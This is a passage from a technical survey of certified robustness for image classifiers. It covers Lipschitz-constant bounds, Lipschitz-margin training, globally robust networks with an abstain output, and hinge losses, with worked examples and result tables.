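Margin training enlarged the certified radius more than a perfect bound on the conventional network could have. The margin-trained network had a median certified radius of 1.02, whereas the attack fooled the conventional network at 0.97.

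Leino and colleagues searched harder for the two points between which the predicted class's lead changes fastest per unit of distance, taking 7,500 optimisation steps from each of 100 random starting pairs. For the local figure, they kept both points within ε of a test image and averaged over 100 images. The search gives only lower bounds on the true constants, and the computed product is an upper bound, so the true global constant lies between the first two columns.

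| Network | Computed global bound | Steepest change found anywhere | Steepest change found near a test picture (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, conventional | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST digits, trained for certification | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, conventional | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certification | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, conventional | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
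| Tiny-ImageNet, trained for certification | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For conventional networks, the computed bound may be too large by a factor of ten thousand, but even a tight bound would not give useful certificates. The true global constant of the CIFAR-10 network is at least 1,100, so a global certificate at radius 36/255 would need a margin of at least 155 between the top two logits. Even with the local value of 96.2, the margin would have to be about 14.

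In the network trained for certification, the upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant is 15.8 and the true constant is at least 11.0, so the bound is at most 1.44 times too large. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 instead would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, which is roughly the most an exact global constant could give. Accuracy under PGD was 69.2%. Overestimating the global constant therefore accounts for up to about half of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the rest must come from local variation in the Lipschitz constant or from adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

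The last column suggests that local bounds could help more than Tsuzuku and colleagues found. Steepness near pictures is about three times lower than the global maximum on CIFAR-10 and seven times lower on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this difference may not be real, because Leino and colleagues warn that the search gets harder as pictures get larger, so the lower bounds may fall further below the truth. They also ran fewer rounds of power iteration when training on the larger datasets, and think that more might have produced tighter bounds. Huang and colleagues, whose local bounds are sound, achieved only a small part of the apparent gain.

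### Can a global bound do as well as a local one?

Leino and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that a single global Lipschitz constant can in principle match local constants on any finite set of inputs. If a two-class score f certifies every input in the set at radius ε using local constants, there is another score g that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all at ε using its global constant.

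The proof builds g from the points of S. It divides the space into Voronoi cells, one for each point, where a cell contains every location closer to its point than to any other. The walls between cells whose points have different labels form the boundary of g. The size of g(x) is the distance from x to the nearest such wall, divided by ε, and its sign is the label of the point whose cell contains x.

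1. Two points of S with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and f would have to give it both labels.
2. A location on a boundary wall is equally far from two such points, so it is more than ε from each, and every other point of S is at least as far away. (The published proof writes ε for the separation here, where its own lemma supplies the 2ε that the step needs.)
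3. The signed distance to a boundary changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so g has a global Lipschitz constant K of at most 1/ε.
4. At every point of S, |g| is therefore greater than 1, and ε · K is at most 1, which is exactly the condition for certification at ε.

For example, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 1 on a line and ε = 0.4, the decision boundary is at 0.5. The score has slope 1/0.4 = 2.5 and absolute value 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 at each point, so the certified radius is 1.25/2.5 = 0.5. With one output per class, the class-pair bound extends the argument to many classes.

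The theorem removes one objection to global constants, but it guarantees little about trained networks. The function g is a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores the labels of S. If S is the training set, g may misclassify new pictures and still certify its predictions, and building g for the test set requires the test labels. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a function, and that even if it did, the layer-by-layer product could overestimate its constant. The slope of g is the same everywhere, whereas their trained CIFAR-10 network was about a third as steep near the pictures as at its steepest point.

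They were encouraged that their method beat box constraint propagation, which uses local information, by 58.4% to 51.3%, but their network used MinMax activations and the other used ReLU. With ReLU in both, the scores were 51.0% and 51.3%, so on this evidence the two approaches were level and the MinMax activation accounted for the lead. Switching from ReLU to MinMax gained about seven points, more than any local bound gained in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

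### Estimated constants for pretrained networks

All these methods need a network trained for the purpose. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead estimate a local Lipschitz constant for an existing classifier. They allow the prediction to change, but aim to guarantee that any input an attacker has altered is rejected.

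Let M be the logit margin of the predicted class, x a clean picture, and x̂ a version within ε that gets a different label. The old class leads the new one by at least M(x) on x and trails it by at least M(x̂) on x̂. The difference between their logits therefore changes by at least M(x) + M(x̂). The Lipschitz bound limits that change to √2 · L · ε, so M(x̂) is at most √2 · L · ε − M(x). With a valid L, a detector that refuses every input with a margin of √2 · L · ε or less catches every successful attack within ε. For a conventional network, the valid bounds are so large that this detector would refuse everything.

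Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate L′. Given an input z, they run a PGD attack on it, stop at a point z′ within ε of z, and compute L′ from the drop in the margin between z and z′. Their detector refuses z if the margins at the two points, both measured for z's predicted class, add up to no more than √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting the formula for L′ into this rule cancels the constant and shows that the detector refuses z exactly when the attack changes the label. If z is an altered picture, the original lies within ε and has another label, so there is a label change within reach of the attack, but the attack may not find it.

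The estimate gives only a conditional certificate, because a slope measured between two points is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and a certificate needs an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that detection is guaranteed if L′ is at least (M(x̂) + M(x)) / (√2 · ‖x̂ − x‖), but a deployed system can't check this condition because it doesn't have the clean image x. Researchers can check it when they made the attack themselves.

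On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every altered picture in the tests, and 62% to 82% of those pictures met the condition. Taking the largest of several estimates raised that share by up to 34.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it required more computation and led to more rejections of clean pictures. At ε = 0.5, a second version of the detector, which also measures how far the input is from a nearby point of high margin, rejected 93.6% of clean pictures. After the classifier was retrained on attacked pictures, that figure fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a vision transformer at the smaller radius of 0.1, the method caught all the attacks and rejected 3.6% of clean pictures.

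## How does Lipschitz-margin training enlarge the margin?

A conventionally trained network has tiny certified radii, and even a perfect bound on its Lipschitz constant would enlarge them only by a limited amount. Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the training. It raises every wrong class's logit by the most that class could gain on the true class within a chosen distance c, according to the Lipschitz bound, and then applies the ordinary loss. The true class still has the highest logit after this change exactly when the image can be certified at radius c.

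### One training step

The size of the handicap comes from the certificate M > √2 · L · c. For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the logits.
2. It estimates L. For each linear layer it runs one round of power iteration, starting from a stored vector u, to get the spectral norm. It multiplies the norms of successive layers, and where two branches of the network add up, it adds their bounds.
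3. It adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's.
4. It applies the softmax and the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the true class has probability p.
5. It computes how the loss changes with every weight, through the logits and through L, and updates the weights.

Step 5 also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to u. This gradient points along WᵀWu, and the next round starts from that direction. The algorithm therefore never applies a layer's transpose separately, so the same code works for any linear layer.

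The gradient of a layer's estimated norm acts only on the direction that the layer stretches most, so training reduces the largest singular value and puts no pressure on the small ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues count this as an advantage over Parseval networks, a 2017 method that pulls all singular values towards 1, because a layer should be able to discard useless features.

Lipschitz-margin training needs two adjustments to stay stable. It increases c linearly from a small value over the first five passes through the data, and it scales the offset by a factor between 0 and 1. A misclassified image gets no offset, an image with a margin of at least √2 · c · L gets the full offset, and an image in between gets just enough to make the runner-up's score equal the true class's score.

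### Widening the margin or shrinking L

In the running example, the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, L = 1, and the first class is the true one. With c = 0.5, training adds an offset of about 0.707 to the other two logits, raising them to 3.21 and 1.71. The true class's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.64, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.44. The ordinary cross-entropy cannot exceed 0.44 at any point within 0.5 of the picture, because the true logit's lead over each of the others can shrink by at most 0.707 over that distance.

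In general, if t is the true class, the loss is

log(1 + Σ_j exp(−(F_t − F_j − √2 · c · L))),

where the sum runs over the other classes. The inner bracket is the lead over class j that the bound guarantees at distance c. It grows if F_t − F_j grows or if L shrinks, and lowering L by one unit is worth √2 · c units of lead.

| Change to the example | Logits | L | Loss at c = 0.5 | Certified radius |
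|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| True logit rises by 0.35 | 4.35, 2.5, 1.0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.31 |
| L halves | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.12 |
| Logits and L double | 8.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.06 |

The second and third rows have the same loss but very different radii, because the loss depends on the guaranteed lead at distance c, not on the radius. In the last row, doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and L, which cuts the loss by more than half without enlarging the radius. Doubling the weights lowers the loss only for pictures that are already certified at c or nearly so, and raises it for pictures that fall well short. Later losses control the scale of the logits with a temperature.

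### What happens when c is too large

A network that gives every picture the same logits has L = 0, so its offset is zero for any c. If its three logits are equal, its loss is log 3, or about 1.10. Once c exceeds about 1.41, the original network has a higher loss than this on the example picture, even though it classifies the picture correctly.

Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that constant functions become optimal when c is extremely large. They describe LMT as interpolating between the original function, which is very expressive but far from smooth, and constant functions, which are perfectly robust but useless as classifiers. A larger c therefore makes the network less sensitive, but doesn't always make it more accurate on perturbed images.

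This collapse can happen at ordinary radii too. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) reports that LMT produced a constant model on Tiny-ImageNet at a radius of only 36/255. This is probably because the offset contains the computed bound on L, so a bound ten times too large has the same effect as a c ten times larger with an exact L.

### The 2018 experiments

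The first test of LMT used 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits and a small network, which reached a median certified radius of 1.02. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so for more than half of the test pictures, no change to a single pixel could alter the prediction. If the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, the same radius allows 0.036 per pixel, or about nine of the 256 brightness levels. This is a weak ℓ∞ result, since Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of the pictures against changes of 0.1 per pixel with the same network, though with far more computation.

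The second test used SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and a 16-layer residual network, in which each block adds its input to its output. With c = 0.01, more than half of the test pictures had a certified radius above 0.029, about three times c. Parseval networks, weight decay (which shrinks all weights) and spectral norm regularisation (which penalises each layer's spectral norm) all gave weaker certificates. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, under a Carlini and Wagner attack that searches for a small perturbation in 100 steps.

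| Training method | Clean | ℓ2 size 0.2 | ℓ2 size 0.5 | ℓ2 size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMT | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |

Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The alternatives limit the weights without enlarging the margin, and they ignore batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of features to a standard spread. If a penalty halves the weights of a convolution, the batch normalisation after it can undo the change. LMT measures the two layers together, so L includes the rescaling.

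The attack figures come from a single attack without random restarts, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Even so, the certificate clearly understated the network's robustness by a lot. More than half of the images withstood the attack at a radius of 0.5, about 17 times the radius of 0.029 that LMT could certify for half of them. On the small digit network, the median gap was only a factor of 1.72.

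Replacing some of the network's convolutions with average pooling followed by a convolution, and increasing c to 0.1, raised the median certified radius above 0.08, equivalent to changing 400 input numbers by one brightness level each. Clean accuracy fell ten points to 86%, and the radius was still well below 36/255 (about 0.141).

### Too much regularisation

Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018), in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, found that LMT trained slowly and underfitted when c or L was large. On MNIST, with four fully connected layers and a target radius of 1.0, the loss hardly moved for the first 30 epochs, and the average margin reached the required size only after about 35. They attributed this to the number of logits that LMT raises. Their variant raises only the largest logit among the wrong classes, because if the true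 class's logit exceeds that one by √2 · c · L, it exceeds the others by at least as much. In the running example, this gives a loss of 0.41 instead of 0.44.

The variant reached the required margin by the fifth pass. On SVHN with c = 0.2, its test accuracy was 93.6%, against 78.5% for LMT and 97.5% for a conventional network. But Ono and colleagues measured robustness only by attack, so these results don't show that the variant certifies more images. On SVHN, LMT was also slightly better against perturbations longer than about 0.7. Ono and colleagues describe LMT without the two stabilising adjustments, which may partly explain why they found it hard to reach even a radius of 0.5 on digits. Tsuzuku and colleagues had a median radius of 1.02 there, with a different network.

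Lee and colleagues tested LMT at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 against the convex-relaxation method of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which is much slower.

| Network | Training method | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected layers | LMT | 56.5% | 49.8% | 37.2% |
| | Convex relaxation | 60.1% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | LMT | 63.1% | 58.3% | 38.1% |
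| | Convex relaxation | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| Wide residual network | LMT | 61.3% | 56.4% | 33.4% |
| | Convex relaxation | 60.7% | 56.8% | 51.6% |

On the last two networks, LMT does about as well as convex relaxation on clean and attacked images, but its certified accuracy is 13 and 18 points lower. The two methods' networks seem about equally hard to fool, but the LMT certificate proves less of their robustness. The gap between LMT's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy also grows, from 13 points on the first network to 23 on the residual one, as expected if the layer-by-layer bound were getting looser.

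### The product bound and ReLU networks

LMT reduces the computed product of the layers' norms, which can be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) demonstrates this with the function |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product bound for that network is 2.

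They proved that no ReLU network for |x| can have a product bound below 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof adds up how much a function's slope changes along a line, plus the size of the slope at each end. For |x| the slope goes from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU network with product bound k can reach a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. A wavy function needs a much larger k even if it is never steep. They extended the limit to ℓ2 by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, which isn't true in general. For example, a column of two ones has spectral norm 1.41 and ℓ∞ norm 1. The network above also has a product bound of 2 in ℓ2, since each of its layers has norm √2.

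Any training method that lowers the product bound therefore also pushes a ReLU network away from functions that bend back and forth. When Huster and colleagues penalised the bound directly in a two-layer network on digits, a stronger penalty hurt clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region. The same happened on the training images, which points to underfitting. The data would allow much larger certified regions. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image with a different label is at least 4.58 away in ℓ2, so some classifier could certify them at 2.29, about sixteen times 36/255. Huster and colleagues expect the classifier in their proof that such a classifier exists to do poorly on new images.

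But the product bound can't be the whole explanation. Leino and colleagues used ReLU and the same kind of global bound in a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and certified 49.3% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. LMT certified 38.1% in tests by Lee and colleagues. Leino and colleagues' loss adds one extra logit instead of raising all the wrong ones, and they argue that LMT needlessly raises the logits of classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image. The two groups trained with different settings, so it isn't clear how much of the eleven-point difference comes from the loss.

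### Which later losses kept the idea

Most later losses for Lipschitz certificates still include the offset √2 · c · L in training. Brau and colleagues trace the cross-entropy of Prach and Lampert back to LMT. That loss subtracts an offset from the true class's logit and adds a temperature. Subtracting the offset from the true logit is equivalent to adding it to all the others, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The hinge loss uses the same threshold but drops to zero once the margin reaches it.

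Other methods changed which logits receive the offset or how large it is. Leino and colleagues put it into an abstain class, and later variants adjust it for each competing class or each image. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already suggested a different c for each pair of classes, since confusing a human with a cat matters more than confusing two breeds of cat. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) replaces √2 · L with bounds that it estimates directly for each pair of classes.

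LMT can lower its loss by enlarging the margins or by reducing L. In networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, L cannot exceed 1, so the offset is fixed at √2 · c and the loss can fall only if the margins grow.

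## How does a globally robust network use an abstain class?

Lipschitz-margin training changes the logits only during training. At test time, a separate check compares the margin between the ordinary logits with √2 · L · ε. In 2021, Leino and colleagues built this check into the network by adding an output, ⊥, that has the highest score whenever the Lipschitz bound fails to certify the prediction. The network then returns ⊥ instead of a label. Ordinary classification training with ⊥ included among the outputs favours predictions that are both correct and certified.

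### Global robustness

A classifier with at least two labels cannot be locally robust everywhere, but it can satisfy a similar property everywhere if it can abstain by returning ⊥. Leino and colleagues call a classifier F ε-globally robust if, for any two inputs with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, either F(x₁) = F(x₂) or at least one output is ⊥. Regions with different labels must therefore lie more than ε apart, and F returns ⊥ between them. On a line with cats to the left of 0.5 and dogs to the right, a classifier that returns ⊥ from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.2-globally robust.

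A classifier that always returns ⊥ also meets the definition of global robustness, so the property is useful only when accuracy is also high. Ideally, the strips where the network abstains contain no real images.

Verification researchers also use "global robustness" for other properties. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) tests (ε, δ)-global robustness, which compares a network's outputs on pairs of inputs from a fixed box. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) checks a version based on the network's confidence, and handles layers of up to 500 ReLUs, while the previous best method handled at most 15 neurons. Both check a trained network, which may fail the test. A network with a ⊥ output is globally robust by construction in the sense used here, whatever its size, as long as its Lipschitz bounds are valid.

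### The abstain logit

Let j be the predicted class, y_i the logit of class i, and K_i a Lipschitz bound for that logit alone. The score of ⊥ is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of { y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε }.

Within a distance ε of the input, another class's logit y_i can rise by at most K_i · ε, and the predicted class's logit y_j can fall by at most K_j · ε. The formula adds both changes to y_i, so the abstain logit y_⊥ exceeds y_j if any other class could overtake class j in this worst case.

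The class-pair version replaces K_i + K_j with K*_ij, the tighter bound on the difference between the two logits.

In the running example, the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the network has L = 1. So √2 is a valid Lipschitz bound for the difference between any two logits, and 1 is a valid bound for each logit.

| ε | y_⊥ with the pair bound √2 | Output | y_⊥ with K_i + K_j = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
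| 0.5 | 3.21 | first class | 3.50 | first class |
| 0.9 | 3.77 | first class | 4.30 | ⊥ |
| 1.2 | 4.20 | ⊥ | 4.90 | ⊥ |

With the pair bound, the ⊥ logit equals the first class's logit at ε ≈ 1.06, the example's certified radius. The abstain logit applies the margin certificate at one fixed ε and adds no new information about the input. Leino and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to running a classifier with a routine that withholds uncertified predictions.

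The network returns a label only if that label's logit is strictly greater than y_⊥. If all logits are equal, y_⊥ exceeds them for any positive K and ε, so the formula gives ⊥. However, Tobler et al. (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that the reference implementation certifies such outputs.

### Why the guarantee holds

Theorem 1 of Leino and colleagues states that if the extended network does not return ⊥ at x, it returns the same label as the plain network F, and F is ε-locally robust at x. The proof takes any x′ within ε of x and any rival class i:

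1. Each rival's logit is at most y_⊥, because y_⊥ is a maximum over the rivals with something non-negative added. Only the predicted class j can exceed y_⊥, so any label that the extended network returns is j.
2. At x′, the rival's logit is at most y_i + K_i · ε.
3. By the definition of y_⊥, that is at most y_⊥ − K_j · ε.
4. Since y_j > y_⊥, it is less than y_j − K_j · ε.
5. The logit of j at x′ is at least y_j − K_j · ε, so it is still higher than the rival's.

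With ε = 0.5 and K_i = 1 for every class, the runner-up's score in the example can rise to at most 3.0, and the top class's score can fall to no less than 3.5. The proof for the class-pair version is shorter because K*_ij directly limits how much j's lead over i can shrink.

Let F̄^r be the extended network whose abstain logit uses radius r. By Theorem 2, F̄^(ε/2) is ε-globally robust. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and that F̄^(ε/2) gives neither of them ⊥. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so by Theorem 1 the plain network F gives it the same label as x₁ and the same label as x₂. The two labels are therefore equal. The midpoint may get ⊥ from the extended network, but the argument uses only its label under F.

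The radius is halved because local robustness concerns the distance from one input to the boundary, while global robustness concerns the distance between two inputs on opposite sides of it. In the cat and dog example, a strip of width 0.2 extends 0.1 on each side of the boundary. If a network abstains unless it can certify a radius of 36/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, then any two inputs it labels differently are more than 72/255 apart.

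### Training with the extra class

Standard training represents the correct answer as a one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Leino and colleagues append a 0 for ⊥, since it is never the correct answer, and apply cross-entropy to the logits, including the one for ⊥. The loss is then low only if the network classifies the picture correctly with a margin large enough to certify the prediction.

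At ε = 0.5, the example's four logits are 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 3.21, the last being the logit for ⊥. The true class has a probability of 0.58 and the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.24 for plain cross-entropy and 0.44 for Lipschitz-margin training. The loss is higher because the runner-up counts twice, once with its own logit and once through ⊥.

The losses differ more in their gradients than in their values. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the true class's logit up and the other quantities down, measured as the change in the loss per unit change in each quantity.

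| Loss at ε = 0.5 | True class | Runner-up | Third class | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy with ⊥ | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Lipschitz-margin training adds the same offset to the runner-up and the third class, so it pushes the runner-up's logit down about 4.5 times as hard as the third class's, the same ratio as plain cross-entropy. With the abstain class ⊥, the ratio is about 14, because only the strongest rival enters the maximum that defines the ⊥ logit. Leino and colleagues regard this focus on the strongest rival as an advantage.

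Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found a drawback to concentrating on the strongest rival when there are many classes. Pushing down one rival can leave another in front, which the next step then has to push down. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the training pictures during the first 100 passes, against about 10% on CIFAR-10. They then tried a loss that again adds an offset to every rival. It raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 to 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so concentrating on one rival lowers certified accuracy slightly with ten classes and somewhat more with 200.

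The two methods also differ on misclassified images, because Lipschitz-margin training sets its offsets relative to the true class, while a globally robust network defines ⊥ relative to the predicted class. If the true class is the runner-up, y_⊥ is computed from its logit, so raising that logit also raises y_⊥ and weakens the correction.

### Weighting certification against accuracy

Leino and colleagues got better results from a second loss, modelled on TRADES, a 2019 method for training against attacks. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss if the network's output changes under an attack. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so that penalty can be too small. The version for ⊥ uses the Lipschitz bound, which can only overestimate the danger:

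loss = CE(plain network, true label) + λ · KL(extended network, plain network).

CE is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The plain network gives ⊥ no probability, so the divergence is finite only as KL(plain ‖ extended), the reverse of the order in the published formula. It then simplifies to −log(1 − p_⊥), where p_⊥ is the probability of ⊥ after the extended network's softmax.

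In the example, p_⊥ is 0.26 and the divergence is 0.30. Adding the plain cross-entropy of 0.24 gives 0.55 (from unrounded values), the same as the cross-entropy with ⊥. The two losses are always identical at λ = 1, and a larger λ gives certification more weight relative to accuracy. The divergence term doesn't use the true label, so it penalises uncertified predictions whether they are right or wrong.

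Leino and colleagues set λ to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 1.2 to 10 during training on Tiny-ImageNet. In ReLU networks, the new loss raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.2% to 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by 2.8 and 3.9 points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it did not change certified accuracy. These comparisons are not completely controlled, because the two Tiny-ImageNet networks also trained for different numbers of epochs.

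### Results in 2021

Leino and colleagues compared their networks with box constraint propagation and with the convex-relaxation method of Wong and Kolter, the strongest deterministic methods they knew of. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | Activation | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 1.58 | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
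| Abstain class | MinMax | 99.0 / 95.7 | 97.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 58.4 | 35.5 / 22.4 |
| Abstain class | ReLU | 98.7 / 94.6 | 92.8 / 51.9 | 67.9 / 51.0 | 27.4 / 15.6 |
| Box constraint propagation | ReLU | 93.4 / 84.7 | 92.4 / 47.9 | 65.7 / 51.3 | 28.8 / 20.1 |
| Convex relaxation | ReLU | 98.9 / 94.0 | 88.1 / 44.5 | 60.1 / 50.9 | out of memory |

With MinMax, the abstain class gave the highest certified and clean accuracy in every column. On MNIST at the larger radius, it led box constraint propagation by about 15 points. As on CIFAR-10, much of the lead came from the activation. With ReLU, the abstain class led by only four points on MNIST at that radius and trailed by 4.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues did not run the rival methods with MinMax because both are tailored to ReLU.

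The function |x| shows one reason why MinMax helps. The obvious ReLU network for |x| has a product bound of 2. A MinMax network can instead map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sort it into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), divide both numbers by √2, and subtract the second from the first to get |x|. Each layer has norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the MinMax network certified more images than the ReLU network, even though its computed Lipschitz bound was higher (12.5 versus 7.7). Its margins must therefore have grown by a larger factor than its bound.

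Orthogonal networks already performed about as well on CIFAR-10. In Leino and colleagues' wider comparison, BCOP, the orthogonal convolution from *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, certified 58.7%, and the Cayley method, another way to build orthogonal convolutions, certified 59.1%. They call these figures approximate because the original papers used different networks and data preparation. Hu, Zou and colleagues later listed the 2021 abstain-class network at 60.0% instead of 58.4%, so differences of a point or two between the three methods mean little.

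### Abstention in a deployed system

Mangal and colleagues distinguish using certification to evaluate a network before release from using it to check each prediction after release. In the second case, a system can reject an input that gets ⊥ or pass it to a person. If the network returns a label other than ⊥, an attacker limited to changes of size at most ε cannot have altered that label.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that a certificate doesn't reveal whether someone has attacked the input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only changes up to ε. An attacker who moves a picture further than ε may reach an input well inside the region of another class, where the network returns the wrong label with a valid certificate. Nobody can tell from the received picture whether the attacker stayed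 within the limit. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal a certification method gives is the absence of a certificate, though a missing certificate is a reason for caution and not evidence of an attack.

Abstentions may be frequent. The 2021 CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly and certified 58.4% as both correct and robust, so it returned ⊥ on 18.6% that it would otherwise have got right. It misclassified the other 23.0% and may have certified some of them, so the total share of ⊥ was between 18.6% and 41.6%.

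An attacker can also cause abstentions. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that any defence that checks local robustness is over-cautious, even with a perfect checker, because it also rejects harmless inputs. On the line with its boundary at 0.5, let ε be 0.3 and let a clean cat picture sit at 0. The picture is 0.5 from the boundary, which is more than ε, so the network returns "cat". If an attacker moves it to 0.25, it is still on the cat side but only 0.25 from the boundary, which is less than ε, so the network returns ⊥.

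The original picture must have a certified radius greater than 2ε to guarantee that the network still returns a label after an attack of size ε. The attack can shrink the lead over class i by at most ε · K*_ij, and the network then abstains unless more than ε · K*_ij remains. The example with a radius of 1.06 meets this condition at ε = 0.5 but not at 0.6. Under attacks of size ε, the plain classifier's accuracy is therefore at least its certified accuracy at ε, while a system that abstains is only guaranteed the lower certified accuracy at 2ε.

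The effect of an abstention depends on what happens next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, list the options as a human operator, a more resource-intensive method, or no prediction. A mail server can hold a doubtful message for review, but a car that has to detect obstacles in real time has little time for a fallback. Lorenz et al. argue that when time or money is limited, every fallback makes the system less reliable or less available.

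A designer can reduce abstentions by asking for a weaker guarantee. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) builds versions of ⊥ for top-k robustness, which requires only that the set of the k highest-scoring classes stays the same. If a network with L = 1 gives "leopard" 4.0, "jaguar" 3.9 and every other class at most 1.0, its certified radius for "leopard" is only 0.07. But both classes lead every other class by at least 2.9, so the network can certify "leopard or jaguar" up to a radius of 2.05.

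## What do hinge and Kantorovich-Rubinstein losses optimise in a 1-Lipschitz network?

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a loss can enlarge the certified radii only by enlarging the margins. The hinge loss does this directly. It equals the required margin minus the actual margin, or zero if the actual margin is already large enough. As Brau and colleagues explain, certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of pictures whose margin M for the true class exceeds √2 · L · ε, which justifies the loss

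max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

In the running example, with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and L = 1, the margin is 1.5. At ε = 0.5 the required margin is 0.71, so the loss is zero. At ε = 1.2 the required margin is 1.70, so the loss is 0.20.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse summed one such hinge term per wrong class. They trained networks on handwritten digits for the ℓ∞ norm, with a Lipschitz constant K of 1,000 and a required margin of 0.1K or 0.3K, and found this more effective than Lipschitz-margin training. Each logit can move by K times the radius, so the margin can shrink by twice that, and a margin of 0.3K certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. The paper gives the condition for certifying radius ε with margin M as M > Kε/2, which is four times too lenient. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* also used a hinge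 loss to train its orthogonal networks, for the ℓ2 norm.

Once a picture reaches the required margin, the hinge loss is flat, so the picture no longer affects the weight updates and the loss does not encourage a larger radius for it. Raising the required margin makes such pictures affect the updates again. But if the requirement exceeds every margin the network can reach, the loss never reaches zero and equals the requirement minus the average margin. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, point out that when there are two equally common classes, minimising this loss is a known problem from optimal transport, and its solution can be a weak classifier.

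### The average margin as a transport distance

Take two classes and a 1-Lipschitz score f whose sign gives the predicted label, and let y be +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The certified radius is |f(x)|, so y · f(x) is the radius, negated if the prediction is wrong. If E₊[f] and E₋[f] are the average scores over the positive and negative classes, then E₊[f] − E₋[f] is the sum of the two classes' average signed radii, which *Pay attention to your loss* calls mean certifiable robustness.

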